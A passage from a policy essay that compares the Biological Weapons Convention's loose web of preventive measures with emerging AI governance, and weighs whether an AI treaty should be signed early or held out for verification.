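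Ostrom applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, firms and households could start cutting emissions without waiting for a treaty. But independent bodies work as a system only if they take account of one another, through competition, agreements or some central way of settling disputes. Participants also have to believe that most others are complying, or many will try to avoid complying themselves. They therefore need to be able to monitor one another and to earn a reputation for keeping their word. *Governing Climate Change Polycentrically* (Jordan, Huitema and colleagues, 2018) adds that the theory relies on overarching rules.

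The web of prevention combines the Convention's overarching rules with many independent bodies, but its mutual monitoring is weak. Ostrom's best evidence comes from small and medium-sized groups managing shared resources. People who share a fishing ground can often see who is taking too much, but a secret weapons programme is designed to be hidden from outsiders.

Incentives also differ between the strands. A family that insulates its house saves money whatever the neighbours do, which is why Ostrom expected some climate measures to spread without compulsion. Similarly, a safe laboratory protects its own staff, and a country that watches for deliberate outbreaks catches natural ones too. But a company that checks its customers' DNA orders pays for work that mainly protects other people, and competitors that skip the checks can charge less.

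Ostrom also discusses five problems with such systems: leakage (activity moving to places with weaker rules), inconsistent policies, inadequate certification, gaming and free riding. On certification, one study of 93 carbon-reduction projects found that in most cases the consultants hired to check them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Ostrom thought a climate treaty was still needed even with local efforts, and called it a "vital, but missing step".

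### Yearly reports and UN investigations

Besides the ban, the Convention contributes confidence-building measures to the web, in the form of yearly reports by the parties. The parties agreed on these measures at the Second Review Conference in 1986 and revised them at the Third and Seventh, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). A United Nations transcript describes the last revision, in 2011, as very minor. The forms therefore predate CRISPR, the gene-editing method that has since transformed biology.

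More governments now submit reports, with 106 doing so in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the parties (CBW Events, 2025). But Smith and colleagues find that only 60 of the 189 parties reported every year from 2020, while 76 reported in some of those years and 35 have never submitted a report. They attribute the gaps more to a lack of staff than to political resistance, because one official may have to collect information from the ministries of health, agriculture, science and defence. If they are right, a missing report is weak evidence of a secret weapons programme.

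Even a complete set of reports would do little to show whether states comply, since nobody checks them. The article *BWC confidence building measures* concludes that the measures have had no meaningful effect on confidence in compliance, partly because of low participation and doubts about the reports' accuracy. NTI has proposed giving the Convention's support unit the resources to analyse the reports. The unit had four permanent staff in 2024, compared with 500 at the chemical weapons inspectorate and about 2,500 at the IAEA, according to Patrick and Barton's *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (2024).

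The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack at the request of any affected state, even one that has not joined the Convention. The Secretary-General can send experts to the site and report to all UN members on whether someone has broken the Geneva Protocol's ban on using biological weapons. This process avoids the Security Council veto that weakens Article VI. But the experts need the host government's permission to enter, and because they investigate attacks, they would have no reason to visit a country that was only stockpiling a weapon.

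The UN Secretary-General has investigated alleged uses of chemical weapons but, as of 2024, never of biological ones, so it is hard to know how well investigators would handle a biological case. It would probably be harder than a chemical one, because a deliberate outbreak can look natural. NTI has proposed a separate UN mechanism to assess outbreaks of unclear origin, so that governments could ask for help before anyone had made an accusation.

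### National laws and export licences

In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state, including those that never joined the Convention, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. States must make it a crime for such groups to make or acquire these weapons, secure dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. Criminal laws can be effective because they let police act before an attack. In 2018, for example, German authorities foiled a jihadist plot in Cologne after the plotters had produced ricin, a toxin.

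A Council committee collects reports on how states carry out the resolution. Smith and colleagues note that by 2022, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted the compulsory first report, but only 124 had sent further information and 38 had submitted an action plan. These figures count only documents submitted, and a country can report a new law while having no inspectors to enforce it.

*Biosafety and biosecurity as essential pillars of international health security* (Bakanidze, Imnadze and Perkins, 2010) shows that the resolution, the Convention and the World Health Organization's rules overlap in what they require of laboratories. A poor country can therefore meet several obligations with one law, while any country that lacks such a law fails to meet several at once.

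Laboratory laws typically require a permit to hold the most dangerous organisms, background checks on staff, locked storage and records of what each laboratory keeps. Inspectors visit periodically and check the records against one another. These inspections can reveal theft or careless storage, but they are much less effective against someone who has permission to be in the laboratory. The FBI concluded, for example, that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

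The rules are patchiest for research that could be misused. The Global Health Security Index, a ranking that NTI publishes with Johns Hopkins University, reported in 2021 that 94% of countries had no national oversight of such research. Accident reporting also depends on the people involved. Patrick and Barton describe a graduate student in St Louis who pricked a finger in 2016 while working on a mosquito-borne virus, and reported the accident only after falling ill and being diagnosed.

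Export controls restrict the supply of equipment and materials. A government publishes a list of items, defined by technical measures such as size or performance, and a company needs a licence to send any of them abroad. Officials ask who the buyer is and what the item is for, and can refuse the licence. They can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they are suspicious of its intended use. The Australia Group, whose members are 42 countries and the European Union, agrees on common lists so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another. The lists cover dual-use equipment, related software and technology, and organisms and toxins that harm people, animals or plants.

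Countries outside the group often use its lists as a benchmark. But its guidelines are not binding, members have no duty to report, and China and Russia do not belong. The controls also weaken as more countries learn to make the equipment themselves. They probably work best by raising costs and leaving records, like those from sellers that helped UNSCOM in Iraq.

### DNA suppliers, scientists and doctors

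Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and check who is placing it. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have agreed to do both. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This figure doesn't measure their chance of stopping a dangerous order, because the customer can choose a supplier outside the consortium.

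In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, nearly all of 38 DNA suppliers filled orders that screening should have stopped. Suppliers can improve their screening within weeks by updating their software, but no international rule requires them to screen. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to rewrite the policy.

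Professional codes ask scientists to consider how others might misuse their work and to report concerns about colleagues. The parties to the Convention discussed codes in 2005 and invited 23 scientific and professional bodies to take part, which was unusual for a treaty that had mostly been closed to outsiders. At the 2022 Review Conference, the parties failed to endorse guidelines for such codes that China supported. A code takes little effort to adopt and might lead someone to raise an early warning, but the whistleblowing chapter in Rappert and McLeish's book argues that official channels rarely protect whistleblowers as promised. The long silence of Soviet weapons scientists also suggests that conscience may achieve very little inside a state determined to pursue biological weapons.

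Disease surveillance is the last strand to operate, because it finds an attack only once people or animals are ill. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may become an international emergency. Many outbreaks go unnoticed for longer than that. A 2023 review in *The Lancet Global Health* of 41 outbreaks and similar events in five countries found that health workers detected about half within seven days. Only about a quarter met all the targets for detection, notification and response.

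Better disease surveillance would save lives whatever caused an outbreak, so it has the widest support of any strand. It would also make biological weapons less attractive, since a population that responds quickly is harder to hurt. But health officials often cannot tell who started an outbreak, and a government can offer an innocent explanation, as the Soviet Union did after Sverdlovsk.

### How weak barriers combine

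The case for a web is that several poor barriers can add up to a good one. Suppose that anyone trying to acquire a biological weapon has to get past five barriers, and that each has a 30% chance of stopping the attempt. If the barriers work independently, the chance of getting past all five is

0.7⁵ = 17%,

so together they stop 83% of attempts. If they always fail together, whoever gets past the first gets past the rest, and five barriers stop 30% of attempts, exactly as one would.

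Reality is probably somewhere in between, mainly because attempts differ. Suppose half of them come from amateurs, whom each barrier stops 55% of the time, and half from governments, whom each barrier stops 5% of the time. A single barrier still stops 30% of all attempts on average.

| Number of barriers | Independent | Half amateurs, half governments | Amateurs alone | Governments alone | Always fail together |
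|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% | 91% | 14% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% | 98% | 23% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% | Over 99% | 40% | 30% |

The barriers stop fewer attempts in the mixed group than the independent calculation predicts because an attempt that gets past the first barrier is more likely to be a government's. The second barrier's chance of stopping it is therefore about 21%, down from 30%. Anyone who estimated each barrier's strength from its average record, then multiplied the chances of getting past each one, would be far too optimistic about stopping governments.

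A single cause can also make several barriers fail together. Smith and colleagues report that regulators in several countries postponed many inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health services were already overstretched. A cut in one government's budget could weaken its laboratory inspections, export licensing and disease surveillance in the same year. In their table of strengths and weaknesses, Jordan and colleagues say that a polycentric system may be more robust because other parts can step in when one fails, or less robust because many parts depend on the same funding or political support.

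A new barrier is most useful when it depends on different people than the existing barriers do. A second national law adds almost no protection against a government running a secret programme, because that government enforces both laws. A foreign exporter's refusal to supply the programme is at least outside the government's control.

### The critics' case

The web's most serious weakness as a replacement for inspectors is that much of it depends on the state under suspicion. National laboratory law, the reports under Resolution 1540, professional codes and outbreak notifications all pass through that state's government, and Resolution 1540 is aimed at groups outside government. The Soviet Union could have had excellent laws on laboratory safety and still exempted Biopreparat. That leaves foreign intelligence, a UN investigation after an attack, and export controls, which do little to hinder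 a country with its own biotechnology industry.

Gaps and voluntary membership are a smaller problem, because governments know how to fix them. They could make DNA screening compulsory or pay for more laboratory inspectors. Patrick and Barton suggest that willing countries should move ahead in small coalitions. Patrick and Barton point to the Financial Action Task Force, which the United States and its allies set up to fight money laundering, and to a partnership that forty states and the European Union formed in 2018 to collect evidence on users of chemical weapons and punish them. Such groups can act without consensus, but they would leave out the countries their members most suspect.

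Some preventive measures conflict with each other. When the astronomer Martin Rees called for restraint on risky science in 2006, the security engineer Ross Anderson replied that controls on biology were "particularly foolish", because natural diseases kill millions. Anderson argued that if Western universities refused to train Sudanese pathologists, Sudan would have a weaker health service and an outbreak there could spread. Disease surveillance needs trained people and good laboratories everywhere, and visa rules and export controls restrict both. The dispute over Article X, on sharing technology, is partly about this conflict.

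Other critics think the web has relieved governments of pressure to build an inspectorate. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, call the Biological Weapons Convention a crucial component of the web and conclude that its persistent weakness has wasted two decades. Some evidence suggests that governments offered the web as an alternative to an inspectorate. In November 2001, a few months after rejecting the protocol, President Bush proposed stricter national criminal laws, a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks, and a code of ethics for scientists. The parties then spent 2003 to 2005 discussing similar subjects.

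But the Convention would probably have lacked an inspectorate even without the web, because the protocol had already failed. Work on the web also has not stopped governments from returning to verification, and the Working Group's agenda covers both (CBW Events, 2026). A stronger complaint is that work on the web can look like progress on compliance. When a government passes a laboratory law and files its reports, it makes terrorism harder, but other states learn little about whether it has a weapons programme.

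In 2020 President Tokayev of Kazakhstan called for an International Agency for Biological Safety, which would give the web of prevention a central body. Under the version presented to the parties in 2021, it would collect and analyse compulsory yearly reports, promote common laboratory standards, coordinate emergency help and create "a system of checks and guarantees" that states use biotechnology peacefully. This would provide some of the mutual monitoring that Ostrom thought necessary. Patrick and Barton expect the agency to be very difficult to set up, since it would need the agreement of the United States, China and Russia.

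### The AI counterparts in late 2026

AI has acquired much of a web of prevention without a treaty at its centre. The oldest part is the company safety framework, in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. According to the evaluator METR, twelve companies had published one by December 2025. None of them was Chinese, although Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. A company can also rewrite its own framework. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies reason this way, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their precautions.

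Some of these promises are becoming legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and, from August 2026, can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Convention gives nobody a comparable right to examine a laboratory. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed the code when it opened in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

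In the United States the main AI rules have come from the states. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The Californian and European rules cover different sets of companies and set different deadlines, the sort of inconsistency Ostrom warned about. However, a developer that sells worldwide may follow the stricter rule everywhere.

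The web of prevention for biological weapons has no close equivalent to the government institutes that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Most of this testing depends on agreements with developers, who could withdraw. An institute can find out what a model can do under test conditions, but it cannot detect a model that nobody has shown it.

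Of these measures, export controls affect governments the most. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands have restricted some of the machines that make them. Because there are so few suppliers, these controls can be much more effective than those on biological equipment, although smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. The controls also depend heavily on United States policy. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers a chip that the rules had barred them from buying. The Australia Group's common lists are harder for a single member to change.

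| Biological strand | Nearest AI counterpart | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The Convention's ban | None of general scope | No agreed rule for the other strands to support |
| Yearly reports between states | Company frameworks and reports on models | Governments do not regularly declare their own AI programmes |
| UN investigation of alleged attacks | None | No agreed body to establish what happened |
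| Resolution 1540 | None | No duty on all states to pass AI laws |
| National laboratory law | EU and California law | Most countries have nothing similar |
| Australia Group | Chip controls by the United States and some allies | No standing group with common lists |
| DNA synthesis screening | Companies' checks on users of their models and data centres | Downloaded models escape the checks |
| Professional codes | Company pledges; protection for whistleblowers | No shared professional standard |
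| Disease surveillance | Incident reports to EU and Californian officials | No worldwide reporting duty |

Customer checks could become a more important part of prevention. Companies that sell access to their AI models already block some requests and close the accounts of people who misuse them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies renting out computing power should verify their foreign customers, similar to the checks DNA suppliers make. A customer refused by one company can try another, as with DNA, or avoid the checks by downloading an open-weight model.

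The AI strands are less independent than they appear in the table. A framework, a pre-release test and an incident report all rely on what the same developer chooses to disclose, so a company that hid a dangerous result could defeat all three. Outside evaluators with access to internal data, as METR had at Anthropic, reduce this dependence, and so do employees who are free to speak. Mutual monitoring should be easier in AI than in biology, because only a few companies train the most powerful models, they watch one another closely, and their engineers often change employers.

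These measures do little to constrain government projects. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, company frameworks bind only the companies that write them, and testing institutes belong to the governments whose projects other countries would most want to examine. The web would barely constrain a state that secretly trained a model for its own armed forces, unless that state had to buy its chips abroad.

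## What the precedent predicts for an AI agency

The web of AI controls has no treaty at its centre. If governments negotiate one, the Convention's history suggests six predictions:

1. Governments will agree on principles before they agree on any means of checking them.
2. The secretariat will be small and mainly administrative.
3. Decisions will need consensus, so one state will be able to block changes.
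4. Scientific advice will advance before inspection does.
5. Violations will come to light through intelligence services and insiders.
6. A treaty signed without verification will stay that way for decades.

Any of these predictions could turn out to be false. No worldwide treaty yet restricts the development of advanced AI, so the only evidence comes from advisory bodies, talks and declarations that might lead to one. We would see some of the same evidence if AI were heading toward an inspectorate like the IAEA, so a prediction can come true without adding much support for the comparison with biology.

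### Principles before checks

A government gives up very little by agreeing to a principle. It can announce the agreement at once, interpret the words in its own way and keep its secrets. To agree on inspections, governments also have to settle what counts as a violation, which sites inspectors may enter and who pays.

Diplomacy on AI has followed this pattern. At a summit in Britain in 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI carries international risks, as Wasil and colleagues recount. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human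 control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement. It is therefore weaker than the Convention, which has a published text that governments can quote when they hold each other to their promises.

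On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a more formal agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first prediction could fail if "independent checks" comes to mean that an outside body may examine developers in every country that signs. If each country appoints its own evaluators instead, the compact will resemble the Convention's Article IV, which leaves enforcement to national law.

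Early statements of principle are weak evidence that AI governance will follow the biological precedent, because nuclear control also began with such statements. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for effective safeguards on atomic energy, more than a decade before the IAEA existed. The text of the first binding AI treaty will be a better test, because the nuclear and chemical treaties required inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, and the Chemical Weapons Convention contained its own inspection rules.

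### A small secretariat

The Convention's parties had no permanent staff until 2006, 31 years after the treaty entered into force, when they created an Implementation Support Unit. The unit works from the UN disarmament office in Geneva, but the parties pay for all of it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). It organises meetings, collects the yearly reports and encourages more states to join. In 2022 the parties expanded it from three posts to four. Five officers and an intern from the unit served at the parties' annual meeting in December 2025.

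UNODA puts the Convention's annual budget at just over $2.1 million, or about €1.9 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate's adopted budget for 2026 is more than 40 times as large (OPCW (2025)), and the IAEA spends more than 200 times as much as the Convention.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 posts | About 500 | About 2,500 |
| Annual budget | About €1.9 million | €82.9 million (2026) | Over €400 million |
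| Part of it for verification | None | €33.2 million (2026) | $164.3 million (2022) |
| Inspection work | None | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 | Over 3,000 verification activities in 2024 |

A secretariat that only runs meetings needs few people, and a staff that small can't build the expertise that might persuade governments to give it harder work. Many governments also refuse on principle to increase their spending on international bodies. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports that the next steps under discussion in Geneva would cost two to three times the current budget, and recommends that diplomats start preparing their finance ministries. Even at the top of that range, the total would be under $7 million a year.

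However, governments can change their minds about how large an agency should be. The organisation that the United States proposed in 2024 would have cost about half as much as the OPCW, and more than 20 times the Convention's present budget. *End of the first week* (CBW Events, 2024) reports that the American delegation said visits to biodefence sites and maximum-containment laboratories would be mandatory, and suggested that they could replace routine verification visits. The delegation compared the Convention's separate topics to unassembled car parts. Sweden preferred a small organisation, and compared the choice to one between a Fiat Uno and a school bus.

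The international AI bodies are also small. A UN scientific panel has 40 members, who serve as individual experts, and the network that links national AI institutes has no inspectors. But the national institutes are much larger than the Convention's support unit. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has more than 100 technical staff. An AI agency could borrow their staff, as the UN commission in Iraq borrowed experts from governments. But American intelligence penetrated that commission's teams, so China might not admit borrowed inspectors. The second prediction holds for today's AI secretariats, but a small secretariat would limit an AI agency less than it limits the Convention.

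### One state's power to block

Governments like the consensus rule because it protects them from being outvoted on their own security. It also lets any of them demand something in return for agreeing. Abandoning the rule would itself require consensus.

In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for the Convention's three-day annual meeting. They adopted an agenda but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and finished on the first day, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They failed to agree because Russia objected to how observers may take part. The same objection has made every annual meeting since 2022 little more than a formality and has kept the parties from properly discussing the budget in that time, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting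 of States* (2025). In 2024, Russia also blocked a plan to hold a special conference that would have set up new bodies for scientific advice and for cooperation. Iran used the same blocking power to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences.

The AI record is mixed. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Under the Convention's rules, the American objection alone would have blocked the appointments. But the vote did not oblige the United States, whose companies make the strongest public models, to cooperate with the panel.

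Blocking is more likely in the forums where the leading AI powers might accept obligations. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could each hold up the Manchester Compact. Either Washington or Beijing could also stop talks between the two. The third prediction has failed for UN scientific advice, but it could easily come true for a binding agreement.

The history of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties suggests that states can accept majority decisions even on compliance. In 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, and in 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights. An AI treaty that let its members vote on whether one of them had broken the rules would differ from the Biological Weapons Convention in one of the most important ways.

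### Scientists before inspectors

Scientific advice is easier for governments to agree on than inspection, because they can share evidence about risks without opening any laboratory and can ignore the advice they receive. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found measurable progress at the Convention's August 2026 talks, particularly on a new body for reviewing science and technology. CBW Events reports that this body would send the parties a report every year and a compilation every five years, and that its experts would serve as individuals rather than as delegates. Verification was left to a future working group.

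AI governance has developed in the same order, but much faster. The UN panel must publish yearly assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. Nine countries and the European Union founded the network of national institutes in November 2024 to compare methods of testing models. About a year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China is not a member of the network. Neither the panel nor the network can enter a data centre without an invitation.

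This fits the fourth prediction, but scientists came before inspectors in nuclear control too. The difference may be in what governments asked the scientists to study. In 1946 a scientific committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission considered whether control was technically possible, and found no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The UN's AI panel studies the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, so its members could do excellent work without bringing inspection closer.

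Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want researchers to work on the harder question of verification. They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, such as the neutron readings that identified banned missiles under the 1987 treaty. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI model will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty on how models behave, but a much weaker one to a treaty on large training runs, because inspectors can physically check chips and electricity use. If governments asked the UN panel or a joint American and Chinese group to try out inspections at a real data centre, AI governance would look considerably less like the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

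### Exposure by spies and insiders

The fifth prediction is that evidence of cheating will come from people who already have access or from foreign intelligence. This follows almost automatically when no inspector has a right to look, but nobody can test it on AI until there is a treaty to violate. It also does little to distinguish the Convention from the nuclear precedent, since outsiders exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites too. The precedents differ more in what happened after exposure, because the IAEA could follow up within months and the Convention has no inspectors to send.

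After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but if one side suspected the other of hiding something, it could only ask, as under the consultation procedure in the Convention's Article V. The channel does not by itself suggest that AI will go without inspections, as biological weapons have, because Washington and Moscow set up a crisis hotline in 1963 and later agreed to inspect each other's missiles. The first serious accusation will be more informative, particularly if the accused government lets outsiders in.

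### Lock-in and its limits

The sixth prediction is the strongest reason against an early, unverified agreement. Lock-in means that an arrangement becomes harder to change because it exists. This could happen to a treaty without inspectors in several ways. A state that wants inspections can refuse to sign without them, but once it has signed, the other parties have their ban and no longer need to offer it anything. Companies and defence laboratories get used to working without inspections and come to see them as a new burden. The treaty's rules may also make it hard to change. The Biological Weapons Convention's rules do this, because its parties decide by consensus and an amendment binds only those that accept it.

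The Convention's timetable shows how long results can take. CBW Events hopes that substantive negotiations on verification will follow the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032, when the treaty will have been in force for 57 years. In August 2026 the chair of the talks suggested looking for measures that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately.

Critics of the lock-in argument reply that states keep a regime only while it suits them. American policy on biological verification has changed several times since 2001. The limits on missile defence that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1972 looked permanent, but the United States withdrew from them thirty years later. CBW Events reports that some individual delegates in Geneva are already wondering whether another forum might be better for strengthening controls on biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who writes the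 reports, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so moving the work there would remove one of the main obstacles to agreement.

The best counterexample is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Many Americans doubted that seismologists could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from abroad, and the United States did not ratify the treaty. Both governments said they would respect the limit anyway. In 1988, after relations had improved, each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The two governments agreed on a new verification protocol in 1990, 16 years after signing the treaty, and the treaty entered into force that December.

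This case supports part of each argument. Changed interests made the agreement possible, as the critics would expect. But the United States had also kept its bargaining power by not ratifying, whereas the Convention's parties gave theirs up when they ratified. Negotiators who want to add checks later therefore need to hold back something the other side values, such as ratification.

Verification can be easier to end than to establish. In August 2022, Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It suspended its participation six months later. Both sides said they would keep to the limits (Wasil et al.). The treaty expired in February 2026.

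The Convention's record is limited evidence about lock-in. If a treaty had a 1% chance each year of gaining verification, it would have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of going 50 years without it. At 2% a year, that chance would be 36%, and at 5%, about 8%. The Convention's history is therefore evidence against a yearly chance much above 5%, but it is too little evidence to choose between lower rates, and it covers only one treaty. For AI, even 5% would be discouraging, because an unverified treaty would have only a 23% chance of gaining inspectors within five years. By then, the compute needed to train a dangerous model might have fallen a great deal.

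### What nuclear and chemical history would predict instead

The IAEA at first inspected only certain reactors and fuel, because the countries that supplied them wanted assurance that the buyers would not use them for weapons. Most countries did not promise to accept inspection of all their nuclear material until after 1968. If AI followed this course, the first inspections would probably be a condition of trade. The United States might, for example, sell advanced chips only to buyers that let inspectors count them, and a general treaty might come years later.

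If AI followed the chemical precedent, a treaty would take longer to arrive but would be more complete. Governments would spend years negotiating a detailed text, developers would help write the rules on confidential information, and the inspectorate would be designed before the treaty opened for signature.

| What to watch | If AI follows biology | If AI follows nuclear or chemical control | Position in December 2026 |
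|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the first binding treaty | Leaves checks for later | Obliges members to accept inspectors | No such treaty |
| Conditions on chip sales | Promises about use | Inspectors count the chips | No international inspection |
| Rulings on compliance | By consensus | By vote | No body makes them |
| Task given to scientists | Assess the risks | Test ways of inspecting | Mostly risks |
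| After a serious accusation | Consultation | A visit | A channel for incidents |
| After a hidden violation | Talks on reform stall | Members strengthen inspections | No case yet |

Some of these observations are much stronger evidence than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Say someone thinks the biological and nuclear outcomes are equally likely. An early declaration without checks has a 90% chance of appearing on the way to the biological outcome and a 70% chance on the way to the nuclear one. Seeing one such declaration raises the probability of the biological outcome only from 50% to 56%, and three independent observations of this kind raise it to 68%. If a treaty then gave inspectors a right to enter data centres, which has a 5% chance under the biological precedent and a 60% chance under the nuclear one, the probability would fall from 68% to 15%.

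Most AI diplomacy so far has consisted of declarations. This is consistent with the argument from biotechnology, but it would have been nearly as likely if AI were going to have an agency like the IAEA.

Different kinds of AI might also follow different precedents, as Vermeer suggests. A treaty might one day allow inspectors to visit the largest data centres, while governments rely on national law and professional norms for downloadable models.

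### An early agreement or a verified one

Governments that want an AI agreement have to decide whether to accept an unverified one now, hold out for a verified one, or begin with a narrow rule that inspectors can already check.

An early agreement would give governments a shared rule to cite and a reason to pass national laws. It could also include modest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what anyone may build. Fujimoto and Benz suggest these as an earlier step than arms control, which they think may be too soon for AI because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. The Convention's yearly reports are a discouraging example of such measures, since many parties don't submit them and nobody checks them. An unverified limit on AI would be more dangerous than an unverified report, because a government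 that obeyed the limit could fall behind one that cheated.

Holding out for better terms preserves bargaining power but leaves the world without a rule in the meantime, and it may achieve nothing. France refused to sign the Convention for twelve years because the treaty lacked international controls, then joined without getting them. A government whose participation the others badly need, such as the United States or China in AI, would have a much better chance of getting the terms it wants.

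The choice depends largely on whether holding out makes verification more likely. Suppose an agreement matters for ten years, and that each year under a verified agreement is worth 1 unit and each year under an unverified one 0.3. Negotiators who hold out get a verified agreement after four years with probability *p*, and otherwise get nothing, so they can expect 6*p*. Negotiators who sign at once get 3 units, and have a probability *q* of adding verification after four years, which would be worth another 0.7 in each of the remaining six. Holding out is better only if

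6p > 3 + 4.2q.

If lock-in is strong and *q* is 10%, holding out makes sense when *p* is above 57%. If *q* is 40%, *p* has to be above 78%. If the two probabilities are equal, signing at once is always better. Someone who thought an unverified agreement was worth nothing would hold out whenever *p* was greater than *q*. People who disagree about whether to hold out may therefore agree about lock-in but differ on how much an unverified agreement is worth.

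A narrow rule would avoid some of this trade-off. States could declare their largest training runs and let inspectors count the chips, which would require little new technology. Vermeer observes that effective governance has mostly focused on physical assets, and this rule would do the same. It would also create an inspectorate that governments could later expand, as they did with the IAEA.

The history of nuclear testing suggests that a partial limit can weaken support for a complete one. The 1963 test ban covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not tests underground. Radioactive fallout declined, and so did public pressure for a complete ban. Countries then carried out well over a thousand underground tests. They did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. A limit on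 the largest training runs could likewise reassure the public while developers pursued the same abilities with less compute.

The limit would also have to change quickly. The chemical treaty's members added a class of nerve agents called Novichoks to their lists in November 2019, 20 months after someone used one in the English city of Salisbury. That was fast for a treaty, but if the compute needed for a given AI ability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates, it would fall about 46-fold in 20 months. An AI agency would therefore need authority to lower the limit by vote, or a schedule of reductions agreed in advance by its members. Governments may find either harder to accept than inspection.

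Negotiators could also give an agreement an expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally set to run for 25 years. When its members met in 1995 to decide whether to extend it, states that wanted more from the nuclear powers used the decision to obtain new commitments, including a promise to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban. A similar clause in an unverified AI agreement would restore some of the bargaining power that its members gave up by signing. But if they could not agree on better terms by the deadline, the agreement would expire.
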